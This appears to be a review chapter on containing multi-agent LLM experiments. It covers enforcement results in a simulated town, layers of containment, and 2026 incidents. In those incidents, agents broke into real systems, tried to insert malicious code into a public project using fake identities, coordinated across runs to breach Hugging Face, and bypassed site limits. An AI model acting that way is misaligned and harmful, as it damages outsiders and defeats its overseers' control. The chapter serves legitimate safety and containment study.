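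Penalties did not reduce the total number of crimes, mainly because of Anchor, the conflict mediator, whose profile encouraged it to stir up trouble. The other agents committed fewer crimes with penalties, but five runs per condition are too few to be confident in that difference.

Agents in these runs had to walk to the police station to file a report, and most crimes went unreported. When the researchers allowed reports from anywhere, agents reported about a third of crimes. The record proved 92% of reports, compared with 42% for witnesses, and there were 118 crimes in total with the record and 154 with witnesses. The record condition had fewer crimes in four of five pairs of runs, but five coin tosses would give a split at least that uneven 37.5% of the time. The prompts also differed, since only agents in the record condition read that a reported crime was "always proven".

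Even with reliable proof, agents could still gain influence by committing crimes. Intimidation, the most common crime, gained an agent 80 points of influence, and a proven report took away 210, so it would bring no net gain on average once 38% of cases led to a penalty. Across all crimes, at most 31% of cases led to a penalty with the record and 14% with witnesses. Anchor received 54 of the 57 penalties, and the median time between a penalty and the same agent's next crime was one simulated hour. This is a hard but narrow test of deterrence, because it depends so heavily on one agent instructed to cause conflict.

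### A dishonest host, and the costs of enforcement

The experiments described so far relied on an honest program to check actions and judge reports. Hyland-Wood and colleagues then divided the agents among three organisations, one of which ran the checks for all three. When this host was honest, no crimes occurred in five runs. When it cheated, it allowed 71 crimes by its own agents, rejected all 42 complaints and upheld all 55 of its false accusations.

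In another version, each organisation kept a copy of the record and checked the others' actions itself. The same cheating then led to no crimes and no false convictions. This result also follows largely from the rules, because the dishonest organisation had no say over its own agents' actions. The comparison does show that the more complicated system is useful when the host is dishonest. With an honest host, the central system prevented crime just as well.

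The agents did not compensate for the dishonest host. Agents in the two honest organisations filed 3 complaints on the first day and 24 on the second, even though none had succeeded. They made no more attempts to retaliate than under an honest host, and no agent proposed removing an agent from the cheating organisation.

Enforcement had several drawbacks. Blocked agents wasted turns on actions that the program rejected. In the experiment that allowed reports from anywhere, offenders committed 32 crimes against agents that had reported them. The version with the signed record also cost more to run than expected, and one run reached its $10 limit before finishing. In a shared record, every organisation sees every entry, which could expose private information.

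Hyland-Wood and colleagues didn't measure how much useful work the checks prevented. The loss was probably small in their town, because the program blocked only four of 39 tools and all four were for crimes. It could be larger with real tools, which often have both good and bad uses. They cite a security system for single agents under which agents completed 77% of benchmark tasks, against 84% without protection. Two of the three researchers designed the protocol behind the shared record, and all three designed its rules. They registered their hypotheses in advance and published every run, but an independent test would still be valuable.

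The checks apply to actions, not to the meaning of permitted messages, so agents could still mislead each other or agree to act against a third agent. In the epidemic model, blocking a prohibited action prevents its direct harm, but the agent stays infected and can pass the plan on. The plan could then reach an agent with a tool that the rules don't cover.

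## Keeping an experiment from affecting the outside world

Containment means all the measures that keep an experiment's effects inside its intended bounds. It protects everyone outside the experiment, unlike the checks in Hyland-Wood and colleagues' town, which protected agents from one another.

Monitoring and training also reduce the risk to outsiders. Monitoring lets researchers see what agents are doing, and training makes agents less likely to attempt something harmful, but neither stops an agent that tries anyway. If an agent emails a stranger and a monitor raises the alarm an hour later, the stranger already has the email. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, drew this distinction after an incident of its own. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) states that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the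 models behave as expected.

A monitor can help contain an experiment if it can block an action in time. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that looks for agents trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. The program blocks such actions before they run, ends the task and alerts a human. It can still miss some of them, so it can't replace fixed limits.

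### The layers of containment

| Layer | What it limits | Example | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated actions | Whether an action touches anything real | Arson in Emergence World burns only a simulated building | Make an agent's other tools safe |
| Sandbox | The files and programs an agent can reach | A separate virtual computer for each agent | Stop messages that the network lets through |
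| Network limits | The addresses an agent can contact | Access to one software library and nothing else | Prevent misuse of a permitted address |
| Separate identities and permissions | What an agent's accounts can do | A password that works for one run only | Prevent misuse of what the account may do |
| Spending limits | Money, computing time and model calls | The $10 limit per run in Hyland-Wood and colleagues' town | Prevent harm that costs little |
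| Stopping rules | How long a run continues | Ending a run when an agent contacts an unlisted address | Undo what has already happened |
| Rollback and clean-up | What remains afterwards | Restoring saved files and deleting accounts | Take back an email that someone has read |

Simulated actions give the most protection. In the naming game, an agent can only pick a letter, which can't affect outsiders, so the experiment needs little protection beyond a spending limit. The other layers matter once agents can run code or use the web.

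Sandboxes vary in how well they separate an agent from the computer it runs on. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform on which DeepSeek trains and tests agents. Its containers start quickly but share the core of the host computer's operating system. Its microVMs, which are small virtual computers, have a stronger boundary but use more memory and start more slowly. One server can hold up to 3,200 containers or 800 microVMs. The difference in capacity matters to DeepSeek, which runs up to 380,000 sandboxes at once, but hardly matters for most population experiments, because 1,000 agents would fit on one such server with containers or two with microVMs.

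The platform also lets an agent with the right permissions set up a subproject and give it part of its own computing quota, but never more than it has itself. This is useful in populations that create new agents, because a family of agents can't get around a spending limit by adding members. The rule complements a cap on the number of agents.

Agents must not be able to change the controls. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (Raftari, 2026) recommends keeping logs, network rules and the means of stopping a run under accounts and on machines that the agents can't reach.

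### Reachable addresses and authorised targets

Being able to reach a computer over a network does not mean that its owner has agreed to take part in an experiment.

Several 2026 incidents came from confusing real systems with test systems. In May, the company Irregular tested Google's Gemini in an environment that unintentionally had internet access, and a fictional target shared its name with a real company. Raftari recounts from press reports that Gemini gained access to systems at three real organisations. Google stated that the model believed these systems were part of the test and that it stopped in all three cases, but by then it already had access.

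Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four similar cases, in tests built by an outside partner. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but this restriction existed only in the prompt. A misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet, and Claude models broke into real systems.

To be reliable, a written rule has to become a permission that a program enforces. Suppose researchers tell an agent to test only the practice server of a fictional company called Northgate, and a real Northgate exists. The written rule works only if the agent can tell the two apart and chooses to respect the difference. Raftari proposes that a separate program check every action *a* before it happens:

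*Allow(a) = permitted action × listed destination × acceptable risk × valid authorisation*

Each factor is 1 or 0, so a single 0 blocks the action. The list of destinations would contain the practice server's exact address rather than the name "Northgate", so a connection to the real company would fail regardless of what the agent believed. The authorisation expires at a set time, which also stops an agent that keeps working after the test ends.

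The risk factor is harder to automate because someone must decide in advance how to score each action. The list also needs care. If agents share a service that has wider access than they do, that service needs its own limits. Raftari therefore recommends testing connections, accounts and target names before and during every run.

Raftari proposes this but has no experimental results for it. The closest evidence comes from Hyland-Wood and colleagues' town of LLM agents, where a program prevented every crime by refusing agents the tools they needed to commit it.

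### AISI's July test

AISI was comparing two simulated networks that it uses to measure hacking skills. It tested seven models in 122 runs, and each agent had to solve a security challenge such as retrieving protected data. AISI gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, and it switched off the developers' filters against misuse.

According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in 10 runs took a total of 19 actions aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. AISI found that no harm resulted but acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance prevented harm.

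The activity began on 25 July. On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine and stopped all the runs within about an hour. The alert came from general security monitoring because AISI had no system for watching this evaluation as it ran.

Agents in separate runs also became linked. One left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, with directions to accounts and files it had created. Later agents found and used them.

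Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that its Mythos 5 model overstepped in 9 of 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35. If all the runs were independent, the p-value for this difference would be about 0.02. But most of the actions belonged to one connected line of activity, so the nine runs provide less evidence than nine independent observations would.

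The test itself contributed to the problem. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge within the intended limits. But the prompt can't be the whole explanation, because agents also overstepped in runs where they had everything they needed. The agents also had no specific instruction to leave real people alone.

AISI notified GitHub, which hosts the software project, and worked with it to remove what the agent had left behind. AISI also paused its highest-risk cyber tests. It now requires a reason for granting internet access, monitors tests as they run, and checks that agents can solve each task by the intended route. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that most testing could resume.

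### OpenAI and Hugging Face

AISI's agents used access that researchers had given them, whereas the agents in the OpenAI incident got past limits meant to keep them off the open internet. They were working on very difficult cybersecurity tests. From May onwards, agents in separate runs used a shared internal service to exchange messages, passwords and techniques. Raftari's reconstruction, which relies largely on OpenAI's own report, dates the intrusion into Hugging Face to 10–13 July. The agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process Hugging Face's datasets, saw a limited amount of internal data and downloaded four private code repositories.

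OpenAI noticed suspicious internal activity on 19 July, connected it with Hugging Face the next day and disclosed its role on 21 July. Its monitoring had already detected agents scanning the network in late June, but no stopping rule halted the test. After an outage, staff removed the compromised service and cancelled its passwords, then resumed testing before anyone had recognised the larger pattern.

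Of the 2026 incidents, this one depended most on a population of agents. Each run had its own limits, but the shared service let agents build on discoveries from other runs, so a review of any single run would not have revealed the danger. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have since taken measures such as releasing models to selected partners first, slowing some releases and pausing some training.

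### Anthropic's October account

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes less serious behaviour that the company observed while testing Claude and using it internally. Claude ran commands on a server through a flaw in the server's software, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and bypassed both restrictions on data that required a fee or an access code and limits in its own tool for fetching web pages.

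Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local agencies in the United States. Anthropic informed the agencies and the White House, and judged the effects minimal. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. A single agent could have done any of these things, so they are not evidence of a group effect. They still matter for population experiments because even a slight tendency can cause frequent incidents when thousands of agents share it.

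### How the number of agents affects risk

If each of *n* independent agents has a probability *p* of causing a harmful event, the probability of at least one event is:

*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

| Number of agents | Chance per agent: 1 in 1,000 | Chance per agent: 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 9.5% |

If 1,000 agents each behave well 99.9% of the time, at least one harmful event is more likely than not. Containment that blocks 99% of harmful attempts would reduce that risk to 1%.

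Testing cannot easily show that the chance per agent is low enough. About 3,000 independent runs without an event are needed to be 95% confident that the chance is below 1 in 1,000, and about 300,000 are needed for 1 in 100,000.

In practice, agents are rarely independent, because copies of one model tend to respond alike. If 1,000 copies always did the same thing and each had a 0.1% chance of causing an event, the chance of any event would be only 0.1%, but if one occurred, there would be 1,000 at once.

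Putting all the agents in one shared environment can make an incident less likely but larger. Suppose that one test environment in 100 has a faulty network setting, and that an agent in a faulty environment has a 1 in 10 chance of acting on a real system. The overall chance per agent is 1 in 1,000. If 1,000 agents each have a separately configured environment, there is a 63% chance that at least one will act on a real system. If they all share one environment, the chance is about 1%, but around 100 agents would act if that environment were faulty.

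Anthropic's search of its records fits this second pattern. Its initial scan of roughly 141,000 test transcripts found three incidents, or about one in 47,000. A fourth later turned up in transcripts the scan had missed. All four came from tests built by the same partner with the same kind of misconfiguration, so the risk was probably much higher than one in 47,000 in those tests and much lower elsewhere. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no other case as serious.

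Messages between agents also change the risk. An agent that oversteps may lead others to do the same. Agents can also combine partial discoveries to do something none could have done alone, as they did in the OpenAI incident. Tests of single agents would then underestimate the risk per agent. But messages can reduce harm if agents warn each other.

Two layers of containment that each stop 90% of attempts will together stop 99% only if they fail independently. If both depend on one shared service or password, a single flaw can defeat both, and any agent that finds the flaw can tell the others.

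### Can an isolated society of agents stay safe?

If outside access is dangerous, complete isolation might seem the safest choice. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, argue that this creates a different danger. In February 2026 they claimed to show that a society of agents can't continuously improve itself, remain completely isolated and keep its safety unchanged, all at once. Their argument has six steps:

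1. **There is an ideal standard of safety.** It gives every possible text the probability that the text should have by human standards. Nearly all of this probability falls on safe texts.
2. **The agents train on their own output.** In each round they produce *N* texts, may filter them by their own criteria, and retrain on what remains.
3. **The agents are isolated.** After the start, no new information about the human standard reaches them. Their next state depends only on their current one.
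4. **Lost information can't come back.** What the agents' state reveals about the standard can stay the same or shrink from round to round, but it can't grow.
5. **Rare behaviour goes missing from the training data.** If a behaviour has probability *q*, the chance that it appears in none of the *N* texts is (1 − *q*)ᴺ.
6. **Missing behaviour fades.** If neither the behaviour nor anything similar appears in the training data, retraining tends to make it less likely.

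Suppose agents should refuse a certain unusual request, and such refusals make up 1 in 1,000 of their texts. A round of 1,000 texts then has a 37% chance of containing no such refusal. If the rate then falls to 1 in 10,000, the chance rises to 90%. With so few examples to maintain it, the refusal may eventually disappear.

Wang and colleagues measure the loss of safety as the distance between the human standard *S* and the agents' actual output *P*:

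*D = Σ S(z) × log[S(z) / P(z)]*

The sum runs over all possible texts *z*. The distance is zero if the agents produce every text exactly as often as the standard requires, and becomes large if they almost never produce a text the standard requires.

This is a plausible account of how safety could erode, but not a proof that it must. Step 4 allows the information to stay constant forever. The loss begins only if some valuable safe behaviour has already become very rare, which Wang and colleagues assume happens at a certain stage of training. Their formal result therefore describes the "typical" outcome of isolation, although they call the combination impossible in their abstract. Step 4 also works only if the standard is uncertain, because the mutual information between a fixed standard and anything else is always zero.

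The distance measure can also rate a harmless society as unsafe. A society that answered every request with the same polite refusal would harm nobody, but it would be extremely far from the ideal standard. Wang and colleagues count this narrowing of responses as a loss of safety. Such a society would certainly be less useful and varied, but most people wouldn't call it dangerous.

Developers might also satisfy all three conditions fairly well by placing a safety checker inside the isolated system at the start and never retraining it. The system would still be isolated, because no new information about human standards would enter, but the checker could remove unsafe texts in every round. A real checker would make mistakes, especially with behaviour that its designers hadn't foreseen, and experiments would be needed to find out how quickly those mistakes build up.

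Wang and colleagues' own experiments used agents based on Qwen3-8B and ran for 20 rounds. One system retrained its agents on questions they set each other. The other stored summaries of their conversations in memory. In both systems, the agents became easier to manipulate into giving harmful answers and did worse on a test of truthfulness. The agents in the retrained system were already far from safe at the start, and the average harmfulness of their answers under attack rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a five-point scale.

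The experiments included no system that received outside correction, so they can't show that isolation caused the decline. Retraining itself could also explain it, since retraining can make a model's safe behavior less reliable even when people choose the data. A useful comparison would be a second group of agents that receives the same amount of retraining, but with people screening the texts between rounds.

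Wang and colleagues also cite alarming posts from Moltbook, which they describe as a closed society. These posts are weak support because people could steer Moltbook's agents or post in their names. Agents that joined in with a parody religion may also have understood that it was a joke.

### Network isolation and human correction

In Wang and colleagues' argument, "isolated" means that the society is cut off from human correction, not that it is cut off from the network, as a sandbox without internet access is in computer security.

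| | People correct the agents | Nobody corrects the agents |
|---|---|---|
| **No network access** | Researchers screen the training texts of a sealed population after every round | The society in Wang and colleagues' argument |
| **Open network** | A person approves each purchase that a web-browsing agent wants to make | AISI's July runs before the security alert |

Cutting the network connection doesn't have to cause the gradual loss of safety that Wang and colleagues predict, because people can still read the logs, remove bad data and reset agents, as long as they work from outside the sandbox. An open connection doesn't replace this work. It exposes agents to human writing, so they aren't isolated in Wang and colleagues' sense, but nobody on the web is responsible for correcting them.

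Most remedies Wang and colleagues suggest would work without a network connection. People or a rule-based program could check texts before agents learn from them, and researchers could bring in selected outside data by hand. They could also save the system regularly and return to an earlier version once it has drifted too far. Nobody can write down the ideal standard to measure drift against, so researchers would need a substitute, such as comparing the agents with the original model. Returning to an earlier version should also restore the agents' memories and shared files.

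The argument matters little for experiments such as the naming game, where the models are never retrained and each agent remembers only a few encounters. It is more relevant to long-running populations whose agents inherit altered instructions or build on each other's notes.

### What isolation costs in realism

AISI allowed internet access because human attackers can look things up and download tools, so a test without it may underestimate what an attacker could do with the model. With open access, AISI also saw behaviour it had not expected, including attempts to deceive strangers.

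In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reproduced much of that behaviour without involving strangers by replaying the July test in a simulation. As in the original incident, Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for thinking its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers behaved similarly, but to a lesser degree.

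These replays show that a sealed test can reveal dangerous behaviour, but that its results are hard to interpret. An agent that attacks a simulated person may have correctly recognised the simulation, or it may be using the idea as an excuse. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such attacks as important evidence of a problem even if the agent's reasoning mentions a simulation. This seems right, since Mythos 5 reasoned the same way when its targets were real.

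Researchers also have options between an open connection and none. They can copy the websites and software that agents need into the sandbox, have other agents play the people they contact, or let agents connect to a short list of real addresses. DeepSeek's platform, for example, can allow a sandbox to use one public software library and refuse another. Copies become outdated and agents may notice what is missing, but researchers can measure how much a resource matters by running the same task with and without it, then open only the connections that make a difference.

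The realism an experiment needs depends on its claim. Agents in a study of conventions or voting don't need web access. A study of how well agents find information online may need live pages, but its agents rarely need to submit forms or create accounts. Simulated people can't reliably show how real people would react, for example whether a software maintainer would notice a malicious contribution. To study such reactions, researchers need human volunteers working on a copy of the project that nobody else uses.
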